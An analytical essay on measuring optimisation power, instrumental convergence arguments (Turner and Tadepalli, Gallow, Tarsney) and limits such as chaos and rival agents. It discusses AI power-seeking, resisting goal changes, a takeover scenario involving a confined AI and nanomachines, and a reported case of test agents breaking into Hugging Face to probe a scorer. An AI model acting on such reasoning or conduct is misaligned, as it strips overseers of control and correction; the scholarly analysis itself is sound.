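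A large information gain can leave an observer less certain than before. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one participant imagined building a robot to tidy a room that had only a 1-in-2,048 chance of being tidy otherwise. If the robot always succeeds, the information gain is 11 bits. If it succeeds nine times in ten, the gain is still 9.4 bits, but the builder's uncertainty about the room, measured as entropy, rises from 0.006 bits to 0.47, because the builder was almost sure beforehand that the room would be a mess. With the switches, uncertainty falls from 20 bits to about 2.5, because every setting was equally likely by default. So an agent narrows the outcomes in the everyday sense only if the default was spread out. But it shifts probability towards its goal whenever *q* is above *t*.

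### Chess ratings

The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, converts a difference in rating into a forecast of who will win. If we ignore draws, a player who is *d* points ahead wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), so each 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. Players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance. A player with a 400-point lead has about a 91% chance, and one with an 800-point lead has about 99%. Across these three cases, the uncertainty about who will win falls from 1 bit to 0.44 bits to 0.08 bits.

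If someone has no idea which player is stronger, the default is 50%, and learning the ratings yields 0, 0.56 or 0.92 bits. No difference in strength could yield more than one bit, because the question has only two possible answers.

These forecasts depend on the difference between the players' ratings. A game between two players rated 2800 is as uncertain as one between two players rated 1200, although either of the stronger players would almost always beat either of the weaker ones. Knowing that Kasparov is playing therefore helps little in predicting the winner until we know his opponent. It helps much more if we would otherwise have assumed that his moves were random. A player making random legal moves would practically never beat a grandmaster, so even a 50% chance of winning is a great improvement.

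In *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge*, Ismail (2022) measures how intelligently someone plays chess. The score rises with the points a player wins and the opponent's Elo rating, and falls with the size of the mistakes that a chess program finds in the player's moves. When scoring grandmasters, Ismail left out the adjustment for the opponent's rating because ratings have inflated since the 1970s. Bobby Fischer and Magnus Carlsen both averaged 157 in elite games, on a scale where the average person scores 100. But Fischer lost an estimated 0.75 points a game through mistakes, compared with 0.66 for Carlsen, where a win is worth one point. Ismail suggests that Fischer's moves provoked more errors from his opponents. A player can therefore win reliably without playing perfectly, as long as the opponent can't exploit the mistakes.

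The game also limits what strength can achieve. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* placed games on a spectrum, from fair roulette, where intelligence makes no difference, through blackjack, where it helps slightly, to chess and Go. At a fair roulette table, *q* equals *t* for every player, so knowing who is playing doesn't help us predict the outcome.

### From the outcome back to the agent

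The same two factors also apply when the observer sees the switches and has to infer whether there was an agent. If all twenty switches are on, then by Bayes' theorem the odds that there was an agent rise by a factor of *q*/*t*, or about 940,000, which is 19.8 bits of evidence. If any switch is off, the odds fall by a factor of about ten, which is 3.3 bits of evidence against the agent.

If there is an agent, the observer will find the first kind of evidence nine times in ten and the second kind one time in ten. On average, the evidence favours the agent's existence by 17.5 bits, which is exactly the information gain. So if an agent's presence would greatly change the forecast, an observer can usually detect it from the outcome.

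How convinced the observer should be depends on the odds beforehand. If the odds were a billion to one against an agent, they are still about a thousand to one against after the observer finds every switch on.

The commenter who compared Yudkowsky's reasoning to a mistake with p-values objected to a shortcut in this calculation. Optimisation power is calculated from the probability of getting an outcome *at least* this good by default, but the observer needs the probability of the actual outcome, both with an optimiser and without one.

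The commenter allowed that the shortcut would work if an optimiser were equally likely to achieve any number of bits. An optimiser that is equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 100 bits lands between 10 and 11 one time in a hundred. Chance does so about once in 2,048 tries, so the result is about twenty times more probable with the optimiser than without. Each further bit doubles that ratio, much as Yudkowsky's reading requires. But the first five or six bits only offset the observer's uncertainty about how powerful the optimiser is, and a result between 3 and 4 bits is about six times more probable without the optimiser. Yudkowsky allows for this when he writes that an observer uses some of the evidence to infer that an optimiser exists, what it is aiming at and how powerful it is.

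In *Recognizing Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines explorers who land on another planet and find a large metal object with superconducting wires and hundreds of tightly matched gears, and asks whether they could infer an optimisation process. Readers raised objections that show how much the inference depends on both probabilities. One pointed out that grains of sand are durable and often close to spherical, and asked whether visiting aliens would take a beach for a machine. They shouldn't, because wind and water commonly produce round grains without any help.

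Another objection was that the explorers would only be recognising something that doesn't occur naturally on Earth. That kind of strangeness makes *t* small for an observer from Earth, but it is evidence for an optimiser only if optimisers are more likely than the planet's geology to produce such things. This seems a safe assumption for matched gears.

One reader said the reasoning came dangerously close to the Watchmaker Argument, which infers a divine designer from how intricately the parts of living things fit together. That fit is strong evidence against pure chance, but natural selection also produces it, so it can't by itself show that there was a designer.

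### How a probable target can be small

The passenger on the way to the airport already knows that a capable friend is driving. If the passenger sees a 99% chance of arriving in time, then that outcome takes up nearly the whole outcome space, as measured by the passenger's own probabilities. It is hard to see in what sense the friend's target is small.

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, raises this difficulty in *Meaning and Agency* (2023). If the passenger imagines many versions of the drive based on what they actually believe, the turns vary at random between versions, but nearly every version ends at the airport. To make arrival improbable, the passenger has to imagine the friend turning at random with no destination in mind. They have to forget that the friend is an agent but keep their beliefs about the city.

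The switch example illustrates the same problem numerically. The 17.5 bits is the gain for someone who had not considered that there might be an agent. Someone who already thought an agent 50% likely expected a 45% chance that every switch would be on, so learning that it exists gives them only 0.65 bits. Someone who already knew about the agent gains nothing.

One way to avoid the difficulty would be to drop the default and measure only the forecast's entropy, or how spread out it is. A stronger agent would leave less to learn from seeing the final state. This works when the outcomes are discrete, but the entropy of a continuous quantity depends on the units. If a rover is equally likely to stop anywhere along a one-kilometre strip, the entropy of its position is zero bits in kilometres and about ten bits in metres. The divergence between two forecasts doesn't depend on the units, but it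 requires a second forecast, which is again a default.

The most direct reply is that the default must exclude the agent. Sometimes this takes no effort. A commenter on *Meaning and Agency* described climbing a hill, expecting a natural forest, and finding a grid of suburban houses. The walker's earlier expectations serve as the default because they included no builders. The same commenter judges a friend's competence by imagining what a typical person would have done in the friend's place, and finds nothing strange in this.

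Demski agrees that people can do this in many cases, but doubts that there is a satisfying general rule. An algorithm for removing an agent from a model of the world would first have to find where the agent begins and ends, so it would need an "agency detector". We could then use Yudkowsky's measure to check something we already suspect is an agent, but not to identify agents in the first place.

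People who agree on who the agent is may still disagree about what would happen without it. If the friend vanishes and nothing else changes, the car never leaves the kerb. If someone who turns at random drives instead, the car could arrive but is very unlikely to. If the passenger would have called a taxi, arrival might have been 95% likely anyway, so the friend's 99% is worth less than 0.04 bits. All three are reasonable answers to slightly different questions about the friend.

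The participant who proposed the tidying robot suggested replacing imagination with a controlled experiment. One would record what happens to the messy room with the robot, then set the room up the same way and record what happens without it. *Optimisation Measures* (2023), the forum post in which MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel listed their requirements, also allows the default to describe the state of affairs before anyone optimises, which an observer can see directly. The experiment works well for a robot in a room, but it helps less with an agent that acts once on the whole world, because nobody can run the world again without the agent.

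**Letting smallness depend on the observer.** Another reply accepts that whether a target is small depends on the observer's beliefs. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Garrett Baker rejected this because learning how an agent works would then make it less of an optimiser, and to someone who knew everything "nothing ever will be an optimizer". Nobody would define an atom by how well the hypothesis that it exists predicts what we see.

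Altair replied that Yudkowsky offered a measure of optimisation, not a definition of it. An observer who knows about the optimiser is less surprised by the result, but that doesn't make the optimiser any weaker.

Another participant still thought it odd for a fact about the world to depend on anyone's probabilities. The same oddity arises in physics if entropy only measures what we don't know, since ice cubes would then melt because we become less certain of their state. Altair suggested using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a complete description of something. An ice cube has a shorter description than the same amount of liquid water, regardless of who observes it. He was trying to extend the idea to optimisation but had not finished the mathematics.

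Baker's conclusion also needs some correction, because more knowledge can raise an agent's score as well as lower it. The surer the robot's builder becomes that the room would otherwise have stayed untidy, the more bits the robot scores. If an observer knew everything, including what would have happened without the robot, the default probability of a tidy room would be either zero or one, and the robot would score infinitely many bits or none. Measuring in bits no longer works for such an observer, but they could still see that the robot made the difference.

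### Agents that know more than the observer

An all-knowing observer would not need to think about goals at all. In *Vingean Agency* (2022), Demski describes an observer, Bob, who believes that Alice knows everything he knows and possibly more. Bob can't predict her actions, but he expects them to serve her goals at least as well as the best plan he can think of. If Bob comes to understand more than Alice does, he can predict her directly and no longer sees this kind of agency in her. In Demski's example, he knows how ants find the food in his house, so he could work out their path, but it usually takes less thought to assume that they will find it.

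A commenter didn't see this as a problem. They argued that someone who could track every molecule in a helium balloon would have no use for the concept of density, but that doesn't make density a bad concept. Demski answered that he was concerned about expected utility theory, the standard mathematical account of agents, because its main theorems are framed from the point of view of someone who can already predict everything an agent would choose. He compared this to studying entropy without any notion of uncertainty.

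Bob can also use what he knows to estimate *q*. If he knows a plan that would get Alice to her target 80% of the time, and believes that she will do at least as well, he should give her at least an 80% chance of getting there. He doesn't need a default for this, or any idea of which plan she will choose. He can also learn about the world from what she does. If he knows that Alice wants cheese and sees her turn left, he can conclude that there is probably cheese to the left.

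*Meaning and Agency* turns this trust into a definition that doesn't require anyone to forget the agent. Bob regards Alice as an agent with a certain goal if, after learning her choice, he would choose the same thing to pursue that goal himself. Demski calls this "endorsement". It relies only on Bob's honest beliefs, and it applies easily to the passenger, who would take the same turns as the friend if the passenger were driving to the airport.

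Endorsement has drawbacks too. It gives a yes or no, while Yudkowsky's measure gives a number. Demski hoped to rank agents by whose choice an observer would follow after hearing both, but a reader showed that this doesn't always give a consistent order. Suppose you are guessing a hidden coin toss. Z names the right side 99% of the time, Y does so 75% of the time, and X only reports whether Z is wrong. You would follow Z over Y, and Y over X, because X's report tells you nothing about the coin unless you know Z's answer. But you wouldn't always follow Z over X, because when X reports that Z is wrong, you should guess the opposite of what Z said.

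Another reader objected that children are clearly agents, even though adults do almost everything better and so wouldn't copy their choices. Demski replied that children pursuing their own goals still surprise adults, and that an observer can take a more limited point of view from which the child's choices are worth following. A third reader noted that an adult who had to pick up an object by choosing each of the child's joint angles would probably do worse than the child.

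The choice of default doesn't affect the forecast, because the passenger's 99% rests on what the friend wants and can do. The default matters only for the claim that the airport was a small target, or that the friend's presence was worth so many bits. Anyone who makes either claim is comparing an observer's probabilities with the agent present and with it absent, so they have to say whose probabilities they are using and what takes the agent's place.

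## What can be predicted when the goal is unknown

Suppose an observer learns that an agent will set twenty switches exactly as it wants them, but the observer doesn't know which of the 2²⁰ possible settings it wants. For the observer, each switch is still as likely to end up on as off, so knowing about the agent does not improve the forecast, even though the agent will score 20 bits of optimisation power.

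If we partly know an agent's goal, we can predict more than if we didn't know it at all, but less than if we knew it fully. Suppose the agent has one of *M* equally likely goals, each with a target whose default probability is one in 2²⁰, and no two targets overlap. The agent is certain to reach one of these targets, and together they had a default probability of *M*/2²⁰, so the information gain is 20 − log₂ *M* bits.

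| Equally likely goals | Gain from knowing that the agent exists | Further gain from learning its goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 bits | 0 bits |
| 32 | 15 | 5 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 10 |
| 2²⁰ (about a million) | 0 | 20 |

In every row the agent hits a one-in-a-million target, so the range of likely outcomes is narrow given the goal. An observer can narrow the range only to the extent that they know something about what the agent wants. A claim that a powerful agent makes the future predictable is therefore partly a claim about its goal.

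More generally, the observer's gain is the agent's 20 bits minus the information the outcome would give about the goal. With 1,024 separate targets, the final setting of the switches would identify the goal, which is 10 bits of information, so the observer gains the other 10. Observers who already have evidence about the goal gain more, because the outcome would add less to what they know. If they are 50% sure that the agent wants every switch on and consider the other settings equally likely, they gain 9 bits, compared with none if they considered every setting equally likely. They also gain more if the targets overlap, since an outcome that suits many goals reveals little about which one the agent has.

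### Evidence about the goal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested three ways to predict what a superintelligent agent will do. The first is design. If programmers can give a system a goal that it will pursue stably, anyone who knows the goal can predict what the system will work towards, however clever it is. The second is inheritance. An artificial mind copied from a human one may keep that person's motives, although the copying or later improvements could distort them. Both methods narrow the list of possible goals before the agent has done anything. The third, convergent reasons, works even if the list stays long, because it relies on what the possible goals have in common.

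An observer can also infer the goal from the agent's behaviour. For the inference to be worthwhile, the later predictions must provide at least as much information as the observer used to infer the goal. Yudkowsky calls any surplus an "epistemic profit" in *Measuring Optimization Power*.

Suppose that either an agent with a fixed favourite setting or a series of coin tosses resets the twenty switches every morning, and that the observer puts the odds at 2³⁰ to one (about a billion to one) against the agent. On the first morning the switches show a jumble of ons and offs. Coin tosses had a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of producing that exact jumble. An agent whose favourite was equally likely to be any setting had the same chance, so the odds don't change. From the morning's 20 bits of evidence, the observer learns only which setting the agent favours, if there is an agent.

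The agent hypothesis predicts that the same jumble will appear on the second morning, which would be unlikely if the coins were tossed at random. If it does appear, the odds against an agent drop to about a thousand to one. Only on the third morning would another repeat make an agent the more likely explanation, with odds of about a thousand to one in favour.

A jammed mechanism would also leave the switches in the same positions three mornings in a row, and Yudkowsky accepts talk of goals only when no better description does without them. The observer could test whether the mechanism is jammed by cutting the wire to one switch. If that switch is back in its usual position the next day, after a repair the observer could not have predicted in detail, a goal explains more than a jam does.

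The same behaviour may fit several goals that would lead to different actions later. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Staff at Redwood Research and the evaluation organisation METR investigated the incident and judged that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

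### What many goals share

A passenger who doesn't know where a friend is driving can still predict that the car will stay on the road and that the friend will buy petrol before the tank is empty, because almost any destination requires both. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) point out in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that turning the steering wheel at random is different from driving to a randomly chosen destination.

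Suppose that 90% of the goals an agent might have would lead it to bring about some feature of the world, and that the feature has a default probability of 1%. By the formula for information gain, an observer who does not know the agent's goal still gains 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.01) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.99), or about 5.5 bits. If the default probability were 50%, the gain would be only about 0.5 bits. The observer therefore learns most about features that most goals favour and that rarely come about by themselves.

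*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue some of the same means. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, traces the idea mainly to Bostrom and to Steve Omohundro. The standard example is survival, since a destroyed robot can't fetch the coffee. Another is keeping one's goals. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible has a reason to resist being changed into one that wants as few as possible, because the change would probably lead to fewer paperclips. Other candidates are resources, information and better reasoning. Tarsney suggests that most or all of these means are forms of power.

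### Counting goals in Pac-Man

Turner and Tadepalli try to prove a version of the claim by counting goals. They consider a simplified game of Pac-Man with three possible endings. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three endings.

| Death | Cherry | Apple | What a utility maximiser does |
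|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Dies |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Dies |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Survives |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Survives |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Survives |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Survives |

For each ranking that puts death first, swapping death's utility with the cherry's or the apple's produces a ranking in which survival is best. Survival is therefore best in twice as many rankings as death.

An agent that always picked the worst ending would also survive in four cases out of six, so the agent doesn't have to be a good maximiser. The result depends on the agent's decision changing when its utilities change, a property that Turner and Tadepalli call retargetability. Flint used the same word for the ease of redirecting his robot. An agent that ran left whatever its utilities were would lack this property and die in all six cases.

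Their theorem concerns any decision procedure with an adjustable setting, such as a utility function. Let *A* be a set of outcomes and *B* a larger set. Suppose there are *n* ways of rearranging the setting, each of which turns every setting that favours *A* into one that favours *B*, and that no two of the resulting settings coincide. Then among all the rearrangements of any setting, at least *n* times as many favour *B* as favour *A*. This is because applying the *n* rearrangements to the collection of all settings that favour *A* produces *n* separate collections of the same size, all favouring *B*. In the Pac-Man example, *n* is 2.

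If 99 endings required survival instead of two, Pac-Man would stay alive under at least 99% of the possible preference orderings. Turner and Tadepalli describe reaching the larger set of endings as seeking power, because Pac-Man has no options left once he dies.

The result depends on whether the agent's utilities are assigned to its next move or to what happens later. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game in which the player can begin by moving up, down, left or right, or by jumping. Suppose that every first move except down leads to death. If the utilities are assigned to the moves themselves, most rearrangements of the utilities make the player choose one of the four fatal moves. If they are assigned to what happens later in the game, most rearrangements make the player go down and live.

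A count of rearrangements can also serve as a forecast only if the observer has no reason to think some rearrangements are more likely than others. An observer who had repeatedly watched Pac-Man collect cherries would have such a reason, so the two-thirds figure would not help them.

### Gallow's objection

Pac-Man is biased towards survival only if he can choose his own fruit. If a coin toss chooses it for him, going right is worth the average utility of the two fruits. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to death and the two fruits. Death is better than the gamble in two of them, worse in two and equally good in two. Survival still leads to more endings than death, but it is no longer the more likely choice.

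In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow proves a general result of this kind. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and draws its desires at random, assuming that every possible world has the same expected value for Sia, that values above and below that average are equally likely, and that the value of one world is independent of the value of any other. Then, for any two acts in a one-off decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one to the other. This holds no matter how much longer one act would keep Sia alive or how much richer it would make Sia.

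When Sia has three or more acts to choose from, some can be more likely than others to be the best. Gallow finds that if the random values follow a bell curve, Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an act with many possible results is an average of many random values, so it tends to be close to the middle. An act with one certain result is more likely to have an extreme expected utility, and so to be the best option or the worst. The effect can be small. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, the chances of Sia choosing each one are 38%, 33% and 29%. He also doubts that the effect favours the means on Bostrom's list. If anything, an agent that enhances its own mind leaves more to chance, because it can't foresee what it will choose afterwards.

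He finds two further biases in decisions with several stages. One favours keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia can either keep its present desires and later choose between *a* and *b*, or change them so that it will choose *a*. If Sia keeps them, it gets the better of two random values instead of just one. The better of two random values beats a third two times in three, as in the Pac-Man table.

The other bias favours acts that leave more choices for later. If an agent can take today's prize or wait for one of many others, it will usually wait, since today's prize is unlikely to be the best. Gallow reaches this conclusion both for agents that commit to a whole plan at the start and for agents that work out at each stage what they will choose later.

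He agrees with Turner and Tadepalli about games like their Pac-Man, but he denies that a bias towards having more choices is a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. After each round Sia survives, it faces the same choice. Playing leads to more later choices than stopping does, so Sia is likely to play if its goals are chosen at random, especially if it commits to a plan at the start.

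Gallow also separates what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people with their aims, yet few try to become billionaires, because the attempt takes years and would probably fail. An agent that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to invent new technology first. Gallow argues that we can't assume the downsides of pursuing something would be smaller for a superintelligence. A downside is something an agent doesn't want, so saying they are small for Sia already assumes something about its desires.

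Finally, an act can be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. Gallow notes that people who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either. Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the "default outcome" of building a superintelligence therefore requires more than a bias toward catastrophe. In the discussion of an earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow added that the biases he had identified conflict. There are more plans that involve seeking power, but such plans leave more to chance, and he did not know which effect would be stronger.

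Other philosophers have questioned different parts of the argument. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* contends that the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, such as making success more probable. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow had found goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list.

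### Replies to Gallow

The even odds between any two acts apply to one-off decisions, which leave out most of the reasons for wanting resources. People save money for the choices it will give them later, and Gallow's own result about later choices allows for that. The disagreement is then about how often money, computers or continued survival would widen an agent's choices, which we can't work out by assuming that its desires are random.

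In his reply, Tarsney makes the idea of wider choices precise by measuring an agent's power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. If one position offers everything that another offers and more, an agent with random utilities is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, because any agent with preferences can then shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Such an agent would also accept some loss or risk to reach that position.

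Tarsney applies this to survival. A dead agent can't influence what happens. A living agent could usually get the same result by doing nothing, and it also has other options. Tarsney admits that this requires some idealisation, which Gallow would resist. In Gallow's view, real agents face "grand world" decisions, where the outcomes include which act the agent chose, and the agent may care about that. Being dead and sitting idle would then be different outcomes, and an agent could prefer being dead.

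The two accounts seem to differ here. Tarsney's treatment of survival applies to an agent that cares only about distant results, such as the number of paperclips in existence a century from now. Many of the goals people discuss are like that, but assuming one means the goal is no longer entirely unknown. Tarsney also has a weaker result that doesn't need this assumption. If one range of options contains a copy of the other with the outcomes relabelled, and with room to spare on every side, a random agent is still more likely, though not certain, to choose the larger range.

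He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the other nine at about 8% each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome does better in the first position, while an agent that likes only one does better in the second. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, an observer can't predict which position a random agent is more likely to choose.

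The difficulty largely disappears when an agent has a good chance of getting something close to absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected utility could do better than to have absolute power, whatever it wants. It might still not seek that power if the attempt required giving up a great deal or if its prospects were already good. Tarsney therefore thinks that convergence predicts more about a superhuman agent that could plausibly take over than about an agent in a world like today's. Even the most powerful people today are far from absolute power, and pursuing power can mean giving up a quiet private life.

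He doesn't calculate how likely a random agent is to take the risk. He remarks that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. He would most like to know how likely an agent is to seek power when success is unlikely and failure has serious consequences.

An agent can also seek power without taking it from others. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with anyone's suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that countries seek power without destroying all their rivals, perhaps because they give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

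### Whether the counts describe trained systems

Turner and Tadepalli apply their theorem to reinforcement learning, in which a program called a reward function scores an agent's behaviour during training. Rearranging the rewards corresponds to rearranging the utilities in the Pac-Man example. But they warn in a footnote that a reward function need not describe the trained agent's goals. They cite Turner's argument that rewards change a network during training without ensuring that it will pursue reward in new situations. If Turner is right, counting reward functions counts the ways to train an agent, which may differ from the number of goals the agent could end up with.

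The rewards also have to affect what the agent learns. DQN, a learning algorithm published in 2015, explored too poorly to get out of the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so rewards for treasure in other rooms could not affect it. Turner and Tadepalli contrast it with an algorithm that can explore three more rooms and find a sword there, as well as the key in the first room. If the key earns more than the sword, the agent may stay in the first room, but swapping the two rewards makes it fetch the sword. They expect better algorithms to be easier to retarget in this way, since an algorithm's usefulness depends largely on being able to train agents for many different tasks.

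On this basis, they argued in 2022 that the reinforcement-learning agents of the time were harmless because those agents could not learn the long sequences of actions needed to resist their designers. A lack of power-seeking in weak agents would then be little evidence about strong ones. They also suggest, but label as speculation, that different rewards would give a capable agent different internal goals, much as altering a person's reward circuitry would change that person's priorities. They say their results would not be worrying for an agent that shared human interests, or for one that people could retarget only over its immediate actions.

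Tarsney raises a different problem with the earlier theorems, including this one. They mostly assume that an agent maximises rewards added up over time, or that its environment has some special structure, so they give limited support to a claim about nearly all goals in nearly all situations. He reports that the philosopher David Thorstad examined several of them and concluded that they don't support the claims made for them. Tarsney's own results avoid the assumption about rewards, but they describe agents that maximise expected utility, and he doubts the standard argument that sufficiently optimised agents must do so.

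The hardest step to defend is treating every rearrangement as equally likely. Nobody chooses a reward function by shuffling the values of all possible outcomes, and most of the shuffled versions would describe goals that no one would think of training. Gallow notes at the start of his paper that a system trained for some task seems more likely to want to do that task than to want any of the countless other things it could want, but he grants Bostrom random desires for the sake of argument. Tarsney likewise says he has given no reason to think the goals of real AI systems are random. For all he has shown, they might predictably be goals that give an agent little interest in power.

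This limits Gallow's objection as much as it limits the theorem. Cappelen and colleagues note that his result assumes total ignorance of the system's goals, and they regard the question as open. Knowing how a system was trained tells us something about its goals, which could move the forecast either way. For example, a system that reliably wants to deliver milk quickly has little use for a laboratory. But a system that has learned to finish year-long projects will need money, computers and time for nearly all of them, so its possible goals may share more means than randomly chosen goals would.

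## Whether capable AI systems do narrow the future

The argument's second premise is that advanced AI will be able to steer the world into a small set of possible outcomes, and will have goals for the world as a whole. Either part could be false, because an agent may be unable to achieve its goals, however precise they are, or may not care about most of the world it could steer.

### Steering what nobody can predict

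Some systems are impossible to predict for long because they magnify tiny errors so quickly. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculates how quickly errors grow on an idealised pinball table. The table has three disks, each with a radius of 2 cm, set 5 cm apart in a triangle. The player launches the ball, aiming to make it bounce between the disks for as long as possible.

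Suppose the ball's path is off by a small distance *d*. The ball then strikes the disk at a slightly different point, where the angle of the surface differs by at least *d*/*R*, where *R* is the disk's radius. The bounce doubles this difference, so after the ball travels the distance *L* to the next disk, it is off by at least 2*Ld*/*R*. With *R* at 2 cm and *L* at 5 cm, the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce.

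An error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, therefore grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. This is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball aimed at the centre could miss the disk. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from knowing the ball's position much more precisely than an atom's width without losing precision about its velocity. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball's path for more than 12 bounces. Better instruments help only a little, since a player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can plan about three bounces, and placing it a million times more precisely adds fewer than nine.

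Heninger infers that there is a limit to skill at pinball, but also describes how professionals get around it. They catch the ball on a flipper and hit it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. This keeps the ball away from the chaotic parts of the table, so they don't need to predict its path a hundred bounces ahead.

The limit of 12 bounces applies to a player who can't touch the ball after launching it. A player who can watch the ball and nudge it could even keep it among the disks. If the player sees the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre after each bounce and corrects its path, the error at the next disk is about half a millimetre, and the next correction removes most of that. The errors don't build up as long as each observation supplies at least log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits to cancel the fivefold growth.

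Physicists have used this sensitivity to control chaotic systems. A chaotic system often passes close to a motion that would repeat itself, then drifts away. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke showed in *Controlling Chaos* (1990) that small, well-timed adjustments can hold such a system to any one of many repeating motions, even if nobody knows the equations that govern it. *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the “butterfly effect”) to direct trajectories* (Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues, 1992) reported the first experiment in which small nudges quickly brought a chaotic system from an arbitrary starting state to a chosen one.

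In one case in *Using chaos to target stationary states of flows* (1992), a system that would typically take ten billion units of time to reach a small region on its own got there in about ten units with control. If the uncontrolled system's chance of arriving is roughly constant over time, it had about a one-in-a-billion chance of arriving that soon, so the controller achieved about 30 bits of optimisation.

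Chaos is a more serious obstacle to plans that nobody can correct along the way. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives the example of a confined AI that says something to slightly change the tone of voice its listener uses with the next person they meet, starting a chain of events that ends with factories for lethal nanomachines. A chaotic process somewhere in that chain would make the rest unpredictable. The page also suggests that AI systems may be unable to manipulate people by rehearsing conversations on simulated brains, because chaos among neurons typically makes a brain unpredictable in under a second. But someone talking to the real person can hear each reply and adjust. The page acknowledges a similar point about the weather, which people can partly control by seeding clouds if they adjust the seeding daily.

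*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the argument from chaos would also show, wrongly, that humans can't plan. A sceptic would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities in the world worth exploiting, and that no agent could avoid or alter the chaotic parts. The essay gives the example of a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another), which swings chaotically but stands upright if its support vibrates fast enough. Nobody has to predict or even watch the pendulum's motion for this to work.

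This reply rebuts the claim that there is a general ceiling on what intelligence can achieve. It also shows that the second premise depends on access as well as intelligence. A system can correct its errors if it can continuously observe the world and act on it, but it has to rely on prediction if it can act only once. The same AI model could be in either position, depending on what people connect it to.

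### Rivals

Another agent can undo each correction as fast as the first agent makes it. If the two are equally strong, like chess players with the same rating, their strength doesn't help an observer predict which will win.

How much two rival agents narrow the future depends on how they compete. Suppose one agent wants all twenty switches on and another wants them all off. If they fight first, with equal chances, and the winner sets the switches, an observer can rule out all but two of about a million settings, an information gain of 19 bits. Now suppose neither can drive the other out of the room. Each keeps choosing switches at random and setting them its own way, at the same pace. Whenever the observer looks, each switch is as likely to be on as off, so the information gain is zero.

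In the second contest, even a large advantage may achieve little. An agent that works three times as fast as its rival keeps each switch on 75% of the time, but all twenty are on together only 0.3% of the time. It would have to work about 190 times as fast as its rival to keep all twenty on together 90% of the time.

Rivals who want the same thing can make part of the outcome more predictable. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine two mice competing for a piece of cheese. If one mouse moves away from it, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Game theory has methods for solving such contests, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An observer who can't do the calculation can still be fairly sure that one mouse will eat the cheese.

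Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman have argued that humans using narrower AI tools could compete with a superintelligent system, because intelligence helps less with long-term goals, as detailed prediction fails over long periods. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives.

AI Impacts doubts Barak and Edelman's conclusion. Good rules of thumb for a chaotic world are hard to find and use, and people do badly at many tasks that don't seem inherently unpredictable. On this view, their argument is a reason to expect a smaller gap between humans and a superintelligence, but not a gap close to zero. The Swedish data might also reflect a trade-off between intelligence and other qualities that chief executives need, such as charisma.

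Judging by the switches, the second premise seems to require one of two conditions when there are several powerful agents. Either one agent, or a group with compatible goals, is far ahead of the others, or a small lead is enough to win everything. Otherwise, the future could remain open even though it contains very capable AI systems.

### Goals that leave most of the world alone

An observer who knows that a strong chess program is playing can predict who will win, but learns nothing about what the spectators will have for lunch. The program's goal doesn't involve lunch, and nothing it does to win affects it. In general, an agent narrows the possible outcomes only for the parts of the world that its goal concerns or that it has to change to achieve that goal. The second premise therefore holds only if AI systems have goals that concern much of the world, or narrow goals that require changing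 much of it.

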